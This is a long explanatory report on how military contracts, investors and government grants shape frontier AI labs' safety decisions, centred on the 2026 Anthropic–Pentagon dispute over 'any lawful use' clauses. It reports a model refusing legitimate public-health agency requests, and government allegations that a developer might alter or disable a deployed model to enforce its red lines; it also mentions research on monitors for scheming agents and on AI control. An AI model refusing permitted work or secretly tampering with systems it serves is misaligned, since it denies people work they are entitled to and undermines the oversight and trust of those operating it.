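# Military and funder involvement in frontier AI laboratories and its effect on safety decisions

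## How AI laboratories are tied to armed forces, governments and private funders

Frontier AI laboratories are the companies and institutes that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its research arm, Google DeepMind) and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All of them need a great deal of money and computing hardware, and they depend on funders for both. These funders are investors, donors, large customers and government agencies.

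The military was a late addition to that list. Google let an AI contract with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) lapse after its employees protested in 2018. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024 and that Google dropped a similar pledge a year later. By July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all held contracts with the department, which the US government has also called the Department of War since September 2025.

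Critics of these ties fear that they change laboratories' safety decisions, while some supporters hope that they do. These are decisions about which requests a model refuses, who may use it, when to release it, whether to pause work on it, and what to disclose about its dangers.

Refusals are the easiest safety decisions to observe. Developers train their models to decline some requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT refused a reporter's request to help rank targets for drone strikes. Access depends on the developer's usage policy, which is its written rules on what customers may do with its models, and on any contract that overrides those rules. A developer can release a finished model to everyone at once, release it first to a few chosen organisations, or keep it inside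 the company, and it can pause training when something goes wrong. Disclosure covers test results, accidents and known weaknesses. The developer makes most of these choices itself, so anyone it depends on may be able to influence them.

### The kinds of tie

The largest sums come from investors, who buy a share of the company. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, Anthropic raised $30 billion in one round in February 2026, partly from investors who had also backed OpenAI. Shareholders want a return, so a delayed release or a lost customer costs them money, whoever the customer is.

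Philanthropic grants are much smaller and go largely to outside groups that study or test the models. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists recipients including Apollo Research, for monitors that detect AI agents scheming (pursuing aims they hide from their users), and the California Institute of Technology, for a system to detect biological threats that mimic known proteins. Who funds groups like these matters because they supply some of the evidence used in safety decisions.

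Government research grants mostly go to universities. In June 2026 NSF, the US National Science Foundation, and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, presented a joint programme called AI Forge. It covers three AI safety topics: interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping its behaviour within limits that people can check) and robustness against deliberate attack. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a call to universities, lists awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more for up to a year's work, and DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to the first request for information. DARPA also makes single grants, such as $1.8 million for researchers in Maryland and New York to build tests of how reliable language models are, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*.

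Pre-release testing agreements tie laboratories to the government through access to models more than through money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, examines models before their public release. Its first partners, in August 2024, were Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can see what the models could do without them. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI has also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the current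 administration's priorities, so the terms can change after an election.

A prototype contract pays a company to adapt its technology to a military purpose and show that it works. Deployment on classified networks goes further, because the model handles information that the government legally restricts to people it has cleared. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced such deployments with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted scope as "lawful operational use". Anthropic is not on the list, though its model Claude had reached classified networks earlier than most, through the defence software company Palantir.

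### How a prototype agreement works

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced the four awards together on 14 July 2025, about a month after OpenAI's first became public. Each was worth up to $200 million. The awards were meant to develop "agentic AI workflows" (CDAO, 2025), meaning systems in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision.

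The legal form is a prototype "other transaction agreement". Ordinary federal purchases follow a long rulebook with standard clauses, and many technology companies would rather not sell to the government than comply with it. Congress first allowed DARPA to work outside the rulebook in 1989 and later extended the power to the whole Defense Department. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, explains that the two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate the terms. A laboratory and the Pentagon can therefore negotiate over whether the agreement includes the laboratory's usage policy. The department committed $1.8 billion through such agreements in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024. GAO accepts that the flexibility attracts new suppliers but warns that it can reduce accountability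 and transparency.

The $200 million is a maximum. At the time of award, the government had legally committed, or "obligated", only $1,999,998 to each company. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* and HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* reproduce the Pentagon's notices showing this figure for OpenAI and Anthropic. EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) reports the same figure for Google, and EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reports it for a firm called AIQ Phase. xAI evidently contracts through AIQ Phase, since that firm's agreement number directly follows the other three. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out the gap between the maximum and the commitment when OpenAI's award appeared. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI's public record still showed about $2.0 million, with the end date extended by a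 year to June 2027. That figure is best read as a minimum, because payments under separate or classified agreements might not appear in the record.

Each agreement states what the company must deliver and what would count as success. The term "prototype" is broad enough to include a new military use of a commercial product, according to DAU's *Prototype Other Transactions*, a guide from the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers. Once an official certifies in writing that the project met its main technical goals or produced an unexpectedly good result, the department may buy the product on a larger scale without a new competition. It may do so only if it held a competition for the prototype and gave notice that a larger purchase might follow. The official can certify one part of the project while the rest is unfinished. For a laboratory, much of the value of a $2 million commitment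 therefore comes from the larger purchase that may follow.

An agreement worth more than $500 million requires 30 days' notice to Congress, but the Defense Acquisition University tells officials to count each agreement separately. Four awards have a combined ceiling of $800 million, but each is below the threshold.

Amendments can change the character of a deal after it is signed. OpenAI's award began in June 2025 as a project to build prototypes, but the most consequential step came after the original agreement. In early February 2026 the company and the Pentagon signed an expanded version, and an update of 27 February permitted use across the military's classified networks. One document from this period, which both parties call a superseded draft, included a request for models with "minimal refusal rates".

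It is not known how carefully the Pentagon examined the models before it made the awards. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, a defence official asked about this said that the department would assess risks and opportunities "as part of" the prototyping, and declined to add anything. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, called the answer a missed opportunity, because the official could have promised to go through each company's testing with it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued that proper evaluation takes much longer than these contracts had allowed. Anthropic said that it tests its models rigorously, and the other three companies did not respond. The lack of answers doesn't prove that nobody ran tests, but the official's wording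 suggests that the department meant to do at least part of its assessment after choosing its suppliers.

### What the released contracts contain

The terms stayed largely hidden until September 2026, when The Intercept described more than 400 pages of contract documents that it had sued to obtain. The government had redacted much of the material. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which could affect how its articles characterise the company, but the contract language it quotes comes from government files.

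All four agreements provide for "information sharing" in both directions. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best models, comment on its AI strategy, and brief it on how their models perform and where they expect the technology to go. Google was also to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. In return, the companies may receive military test data and briefings on missions, threats and plans. Engineers and policy staff from all four firms take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The companies must also give the Pentagon "risk forecasting", which means predictions of the dangers that future models might pose.

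Anthropic had already made some of this public when it announced its award, mentioning prototypes tuned on military data, forecasts of how adversaries might misuse AI, and an exchange of technical insights. The newer fact is that near-identical terms bind all four rivals. These terms also bear directly on safety decisions, because the briefings on missions and threats are meant "to inform development / release of technologies". If "release" has its usual meaning, the contracts set up a regular channel through which military needs can influence when a laboratory releases a model. But "release" might mean only delivery to the Pentagon, and nothing in the published material shows that a briefing changed a release date.

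Laboratories can also influence the Pentagon. Khlaaf objects that the forecasting clause lets companies judge the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them and have favoured dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. According to the contracts, the Pentagon asks for the forecasts because the laboratories know best what is coming next. Both could be right, in which case the department would be relying on its best-informed source even though that source also has the largest stake in the forecasts.

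The amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units, including combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations). Its section on "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out. The papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but those companies' classified-network agreements might, and The Intercept was still waiting for them.

### Two meanings of dual-use research

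Arguments about military funding often depend on whether research is "dual-use", a term with two meanings that *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) compares. One, used in US export rules, covers items with both civilian and military applications. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, gives the example of a model trained to help with medical diagnosis that an army adapts to sort casualties on the battlefield.

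In the life sciences, "dual use" usually describes research that promises a benefit but could also do serious harm. The standard definition comes from the Fink Report, a 2004 study by the US National Research Council, and covers work whose results someone could directly misuse to threaten public health, the environment or national security. Such research can be dangerous without military involvement. In the best-known case, scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals, and defended the work as preparation for a pandemic.

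The distinction affects which safeguard makes sense. Any objection to the casualty-sorting model concerns who uses it and for what, which a contract can address. The altered virus endangers even the people who made it, so the argument is about whether to do the work at all and how much of it to publish. A frontier model can be dual-use in both senses. Its developer might drop some refusals for an army but keep those about biological weapons for everyone.

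### Five routes of pressure

A funder could affect a safety decision by at least five routes, and some are much easier to document than others. Contract clauses and legal orders are written down, so someone can eventually read them. When a company acts because it fears losing a customer, the only evidence may be the timing of events, which is much weaker.

Judging by public figures, direct military revenue looks too small to make laboratories dependent on the Pentagon. Such dependence would matter because a laboratory that can't afford to lose a customer has a reason to give way before the customer asks. But the four awards initially committed just under $8 million in total, while investors put $30 billion into Anthropic alone in one round. GSA (2025), the federal government's purchasing agency, announced a deal for Claude across all three branches of government for $1. If money gives the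 Pentagon leverage, it probably does so through hopes of larger sales later, or through other customers who themselves sell to the military.

An "any lawful use" clause in a contract lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, whatever the developer's usage policy says. The clause can remove a red line, which is a use that a developer says it will not permit under any contract. It also leaves legislators to set limits on use, and they may not have set any.

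Classification limits disclosure. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to the defence secretary that Congress had received no details of the eight classified-network agreements beyond the "lawful operational use" standard, and she asked for the full text (Warren, 2026). Secrecy can hide safeguards as well as concessions. The oversight section of OpenAI's contract, for example, is blacked out. Secrecy can also prevent a developer from knowing how its tools are used. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

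A funder can also choose what gets studied. For AI Forge, representatives of the frontier companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies and settled on 15 research challenges, which they plan to revisit every six months. University teams have to fit their proposals to that list, and DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), frames it around the needs of warfighting. Even if no one distorts a result, questions outside the list would go unfunded by the programme. NSF, however, argues that companies neglect the listed problems because they have no immediate commercial use, so the programme may be funding safety research that would otherwise not happen.

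A government can use the law to compel a laboratory even if the laboratory doesn't consent or want its money. It can bar the company from contracts, restrict its exports or order it to do something. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, the department used two laws to designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier could endanger government systems. By September, while the two sides were still in court, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, estimated that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

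## The case for letting the state decide every lawful use

The Pentagon's leaders defend the "any lawful use" clause with two arguments, one about democracy and one about reliability in combat. Some people outside the government make versions of both, including a few who dislike how the Pentagon has treated Anthropic.

### What the January 2026 memorandum orders

The Department of War (2026) made the clause a general requirement on 9 January, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials and commanders a memorandum on AI strategy. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He told the official in charge of acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He did not define "lawful" or say who would settle a dispute about it,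 though presumably the department's own lawyers would decide first.

Other orders in the memorandum affect how much checking a model gets before soldiers use it. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. The memorandum puts pressure on the military to speed up the internal checks that defenders of the "any lawful use" rule often cite in response to worries about it.

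Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, traced the demand to 2025 in All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), a podcast interview with hosts who openly sided with him. He took over the department's AI work that August, read the existing contracts and was alarmed. He said they barred the military from using Claude to plan a strike or even move a satellite. He spent three months putting scenarios to Anthropic, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile or a drone swarm, and the company offered an exception for each. Michael decided that exceptions could not work because nobody can list in advance everything the military might need AI for over the next twenty years. Anthropic eventually agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

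### The democratic argument

When Hegseth broke with Anthropic on 27 February, he accused it of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst with no role in the dispute, makes the point more calmly in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He asks what sets the standard for what is allowed if not laws passed by an elected Congress, and points out that Amodei was not elected and does not answer to the public.

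The argument has four premises:

1. People who answer to the public should decide how a country uses force.
2. The president and Congress answer to voters, and a company's managers do not.
3. A company that writes limits into a military contract is making some of those decisions.
4. The law already contains the limits that the public has chosen through its representatives.

If all four hold, a supplier should add no limits of its own.

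Palmer Luckey, whom Thompson quotes, explains why even two narrow exceptions might matter. Luckey founded the weapons company Anduril and so has an interest in the outcome, but his point doesn't depend on that. Somebody has to decide what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive", including whether a system is defensive if it protects a ship that is taking part in an attack. A company that sets the rule will have a say in what it means. Michael described a small example. Anthropic had drafted a ban on bulk collection of public information, and when he asked whether looking up one person's LinkedIn page would break it, he was told it would. The two sides then had to rewrite the clause.

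This helps explain why the Pentagon fought over limits on things it said it did not want to do. Breaking Defense reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for either of the two purposes Anthropic had ruled out. Anthropic's supporters found the department's refusal to put that in writing suspicious. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails* quotes Michael Horowitz, who used to run AI policy at the Pentagon, as saying that Anthropic did not trust the military to use the model properly, and the military did not trust Anthropic to allow every relevant use.

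Some people who oppose the military's use of AI also accept much of the democratic argument. The Intercept quotes Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, as worried that private corporations now make decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations", including recommending targets and setting the guardrails on a state's use of force. She also fears that a model built to refuse as little as possible would have few safeguards or none. Her objection supports taking these decisions away from companies, but since she calls them obligations, which a state has to carry out, it does not justify the state leaving the limits unwritten.

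The second premise overlooks disagreement within the elected government. In *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate panel that funds the Pentagon, called Anthropic's two limits "commonsense policies." In *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic* (2026), Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, accused the department of wanting to ignore AI governance altogether. Both documents are press releases from the offices of minority-party senators and have no legal force. Still, Hegseth's rule came from the executive branch and cites presidential policy, not a vote in Congress. Legislators also can't hold the department to account for terms they haven't seen, which was Senator Warren's complaint about the classified-network agreements.

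None of this gives Amodei a mandate, because voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president. Amodei partly agrees. He told CBS News that private companies could not keep deciding these questions in the long run and that Congress would have to (reported in Ma, 2026). Michael said it would be "great" if Congress wanted to act. The two men therefore agree about who should eventually write the rules, but disagree about what happens until then.

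Thompson calls his second argument more "basic and brutal". Amodei has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if AI is that powerful, no government will tolerate a private company that controls it and claims independence. This prediction about how states behave may well be right, but it doesn't show that they would be justified. Thompson also grants that current models are nowhere near rivalling the US military.

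### Where the law is old or silent

The fourth premise is the weakest. For example, American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations from commercial sellers without a warrant. In a public statement on 26 February, which Thompson reproduces, Amodei argued that each record may be harmless on its own, but that powerful AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. The digital rights group EFF gives the example of an agency inferring that someone belongs to a particular mosque because they visited its website, followed its social media accounts and were nearby during services.

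Such a use could be lawful at every step. A rule about buying data doesn't necessarily limit what an agency can work out from it, and until recently much of the limit came from the labour involved. Thompson, who sides with the Pentagon on who should decide, admits to "tremendous discomfort" on this point. He writes that many safeguards were really just the difficulty of doing the work, which AI removes. He proposes new laws and stronger oversight.

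Michael thought Anthropic had inflated the issue. He said the Pentagon is not the FBI, and he wasn't sure it bought this kind of data except to recruit soldiers. But the National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, and Thompson recalls that the Snowden leaks showed the agency was "aggressive and creative" in interpreting the law. A promise by today's officials also doesn't bind their successors, and an "any lawful use" clause is meant to cover uses nobody has thought of yet.

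The Pentagon's defenders can reply that Congress has known about these purchases for years and has not banned them, despite objections from members of both parties, so perhaps allowing them is a democratic choice. This reply works better for the purchases than for the analysis, because the legislators who left the purchases alone were mostly not thinking about a machine that could read everything at once. Under a "lawful" standard, the department may go ahead, but it is much less clear that the public ever chose that outcome.

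When the law is silent on a use, the clause lets the military go ahead, because Congress has not yet forbidden it. A supplier's red line would stop the military from using that supplier's product for the restricted purpose, though the military could look for another product.

### The operational argument

Michael also worries about depending on a model during combat. After American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, someone at Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir was alarmed enough to tell the Pentagon. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael describes wondering what would have happened if the software had gone down or refused a request during the next such raid. Claude was then the only model cleared for classified settings.

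Proponents argue that the military should buy AI models only from suppliers that accept every lawful use, because people may die if a model stops working once an operation depends on it. A model can stop working because it refuses a request, or because its supplier switches it off, tampers with it or ends the contract. Proponents think this is more likely when the supplier has strong moral views about war.

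The Pentagon had been asking Anthropic for "all lawful uses" since the autumn, so the raid cannot have prompted the demand, though it may have made the department less willing to compromise. The argument could still be sound, and the four kinds of failure need separate answers.

In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. The episode shows that a general-purpose model can get in the way of legitimate government work, and that the fix is technical. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't change what a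 model has learned to refuse, so the buyer still has to test the model or have it retrained.

The evidence that Anthropic could shut off its models remotely is poor. Michael said on the podcast that Anthropic "held the control plane" and could change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told a federal appeals court it had no "kill switch". S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reported that government lawyers conceded at a hearing in March that they had no evidence the company could update a model on Pentagon systems without consent, although they said an audit was under way. By August the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model stays fixed and that the company cannot access it.

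Tampering before delivery is harder to rule out. In a passage quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the government argued that Anthropic might alter its model "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that its red lines were being crossed. Cloud providers and the department test each new version before approving it, but a test might miss a well-hidden change. But this is true of every supplier, which weakens the argument. The government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings nobody can fully inspect. A contract clause would not help either, since a company willing to sabotage the military could sign the clause and do it anyway. Government lawyers came close to admitting this when they wrote that the risk existed "regardless of DoW's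 contractual rights". The fear of tampering is a good reason to test models thoroughly. In *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* (2026), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, finds the Pentagon's concerns legitimate but complains that the Pentagon wanted broader rights with less testing.

The strongest part of Michael's case is the danger that a supplier will leave. Anthropic's engineers had worked closely with military commands, Claude was deeply embedded, and no replacement was ready. Michael proposed having several suppliers, all on the same terms, so that losing one would not matter much, but having several is sensible whatever the terms are. A contract can also require long notice and help with the handover, and Amodei repeatedly offered that help. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the two sides fell out.

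Michael also said that when he raised missile-defence scenarios in front of about 20 people, Amodei told him to "just call me" if he needed another exception. The story would damage Anthropic if accurate, and Michael expected Amodei to deny the remark. In a later court declaration, Michael cited a meeting on 4 December 2025 as the basis for his claim that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Still, the story shows a real weakness in bargaining over exceptions one at a time, because nobody can run a missile defence by phoning for permission. A clear, fixed limit wouldn't require a call, though Luckey's point about definitions suggests that some limits will never be entirely clear.

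### Is a warning about reliability a veto?

Anthropic gave both technical and moral reasons for its red lines. Amodei told the Pentagon that, based on its training and testing, Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also warned that, if used for surveillance, the model might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Claude's developers are well placed to make these claims about how it behaves. But the company also said that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose. Better engineering would not resolve these moral and political objections.

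Even a technical warning involves a judgement about acceptable risk. Suppose a developer finds that its model picks the wrong target in 3% of trials. Anyone with access to the model can check that number, but whether it is too high depends on the alternative, who might die and how important the mission is. The Pentagon has a strong claim to make that judgement because it answers for the result. A contract that forbids the use altogether takes the decision away from the Pentagon in advance. Amodei's public statement on autonomous weapons gave no error rate, so outsiders could not tell how much of his position rested on measurement.

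*Frontier AI, Anthropic, and the Limits of Vendor Power in War*, from the commentator newsletter Amuse on X, which strongly favours the Pentagon, argues that warnings like this confuse reliability with sovereignty. The military already tests its aircraft and missiles, and its own directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement. That is a fair answer if the testing is good. It is less reassuring because the defence secretary has already decided, in a memorandum, that delay is worse than imperfect alignment, before anyone has measured how imperfect a particular model is for a particular job. Anthropic also offered to work with the department on making autonomous systems more reliable, but by Amodei's account the department did not accept. Joint research could have let both sides test some of the claims they disagree about.

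### Refusing to sell

A supplier's refusal to sell is weaker than a veto because the buyer can still do the same thing with another supplier's product. In its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could drop Claude and find a supplier willing to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic also could not enforce its policy technically or see how the military used the model. Its red lines were contractual promises that the Pentagon had accepted for about two years.

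Justice Department lawyers argued that Anthropic "has no right to contract with the Department", according to MLex's *Anthropic won't be irreparably harmed by risk designation, US government says* (2026). By the same logic, the Department of War has no automatic right to Anthropic's work. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues from freedom of contract and conscience that a citizen must obey the law but has no further duty to help the military with something they think is wrong. Michael seems to concede this when he says that a company unhappy with military uses "shouldn't be selling to the Department of War".

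Hegseth went further by threatening to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, and then designating the company a supply-chain risk. Rinehart accepts that the state should decide which military uses are lawful, but thinks this does not justify punishing a company for declining the new terms. A federal judge has since ruled the punishment illegal, although Michael maintains that Anthropic is still a designated risk.

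Refusing to sell comes close to a veto only when the buyer has no alternative. The Pentagon was briefly near that point on classified networks, where it had a single approved model, but it never quite reached it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) notes that the department had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continued help. These might have been worse than Claude for some tasks. By May 2026 the department also had agreements with eight other companies. The democratic argument would be much stronger than it was against Anthropic alone if every leading laboratory refused the same uses and the open models lagged far behind, because the companies together could then deny the military a capability that elected leaders had lawfully chosen to use.

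## The case for military work with limits

Anthropic and OpenAI both hold that a careful laboratory should work for its country's armed forces but refuse a few uses. Their lists of forbidden uses are almost the same, but the companies disagree about how to enforce those limits once a model runs on a network that outsiders can't see.

The laboratories' reasons for doing military work at all are mostly about rival states. Dario Amodei was known as an anti-war advocate when he was a physics student. In *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, a Bloomberg Originals video interview from June 2026, Emily Chang asked him how that fitted with putting Claude on the networks the United States uses to fight wars. He answered that the world had changed, and pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the risk that China will invade Taiwan. He thinks good AI-assisted intelligence would make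 such attacks less likely, because an adversary would know that its plans were visible. OpenAI gives a similar reason in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), arguing that the American military needs strong models because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems.

Amodei argues for keeping limits because nobody yet knows where AI is reliable or which uses would damage the values it is supposed to defend. He wanted to set an early precedent by approving most military uses and ruling out a few. On this view, a laboratory that refuses military work leaves it to less careful suppliers, but accepting every lawful use would give up the chance to influence the rules.

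The position has some support from people with military experience. Jack Shanahan ran Project Maven, the drone-footage programme that Google's employees protested in 2018. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that people would expect him to side with the Pentagon, but that he sympathised more with Anthropic than he had with Google. He called Anthropic's limits "reasonable".

### Anthropic's two red lines

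On 26 February 2026, the day before the Pentagon's deadline, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) named two uses that Anthropic would not permit: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The first limit covers bulk surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic accepts lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the choice of a target and the attack. Anthropic allows partly autonomous weapons, like those now used in Ukraine, which Amodei called vital. Claude may therefore analyse intelligence, help plan an operation or suggest a target, provided that a person decides whether to strike.

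The weapons limit is provisional. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but objected that today's models are too unreliable and that the necessary oversight doesn't exist. Better models could eventually remove the objection about reliability. They would also make the surveillance problem worse, because a more capable model can combine scattered records about more people at lower cost. Amodei thinks such surveillance is legal only where the law has fallen behind the technology, so it would take a new statute to make the surveillance limit unnecessary.

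Anthropic told the court in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 March, that it had never tested Claude for either use. A lack of testing is a good reason to keep a model away from a weapon. But it also affects how much weight to give Anthropic's warnings about reliability, because the company based them on its general experience of Claude's mistakes and not on a failed weapons trial.

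The company also tried to separate its limits from any say over particular operations. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), a second statement dated 5 March, described the limits as covering "high-level usage areas". Amodei later told Chang that even if he privately thought an operation was a bad idea, Anthropic would not withhold its technology because of it. A supplier that follows this rule settles its limits before signing and then does not intervene in individual operations. This partly answers the complaint about a corporate veto, though someone still has to interpret the limits.

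Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, doubts that the red lines mean much. She told The Intercept that the laboratories had announced firm limits long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. The 2025 agreements with all four companies list autonomous systems among the areas in which the companies would refine their models. Anthropic could do that work without crossing its red line, which covers only weapons that leave people out entirely. But her point still has some force, because a company that helps build most of an autonomous system has less control over the last step.

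### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

OpenAI signed its classified-network agreement on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later described the deal as "definitely rushed". The company listed three red lines: it would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

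The clauses that OpenAI published are less categorical. They begin by letting the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Several restrictions follow:

- Where a law, regulation or department policy says that a person must be in control, the system may not direct an autonomous weapon on its own.
- It may not take over other high-stakes decisions for which the same rules require a person's approval.
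- Any use in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems must first go through rigorous testing under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on such weapons.
- Intelligence work involving private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with the main surveillance statutes and orders. It must also follow department directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose.
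- The system may not be used for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, or for domestic policing except where the law permits it.

Most of these clauses forbid only what some other rule already forbids. If no law or policy requires a person to control a certain weapon, the first restriction doesn't apply to it. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. Fixing the limits this way would be valuable, but the published clauses only partly support OpenAI's claim. The sentence about testing gives a date for the weapons directive, but the sentence about human control refers to department policy without a date, and the Pentagon could rewrite its own policy. An unpublished clause may deal with this.

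On 2 March OpenAI and the department added stronger language on surveillance. It bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, which both sides understand to include deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". According to OpenAI, the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

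The amendment goes beyond existing law, because agencies may otherwise buy such data without a warrant. It also comes close to one of the limits that led the Pentagon to break with Anthropic three days earlier. OpenAI wrote that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal, and that it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every laboratory. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for information about Americans that the military collects by accident while looking for something else. The promise about intelligence agencies appears in OpenAI's summary but not in the clauses it quotes, so its legal force is unclear.

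### Four ways to enforce a limit

A developer can write a ban into the contract or cite existing law in it. It can train the model to refuse banned requests. It can also keep control of the deployment by running the model itself and having its own security-cleared staff watch how people use it.

Anthropic relied mostly on a contractual ban, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it could not enforce technically. Claude Gov, the version built for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Fortune (2026) reports that Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the software platforms and cloud services that hosted Claude on classified networks. Those contractors may be able to see more of how Claude is used than Anthropic can, but they also want to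 keep the Pentagon as a customer, so in practice it is mostly up to the military to check its own compliance with the ban.

Anthropic seems to have claimed more visibility into the Pentagon's use of Claude before the lawsuit than after it. In February, a source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) doubted the company's claim that it could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use of Claude. By April, Axios reported, Anthropic had told an appeals court that it had no visibility after deployment. The later claim was convenient for Anthropic, which had been accused of being able to interfere, but it is also better supported, since the government did not dispute that Anthropic can't see the military's prompts.

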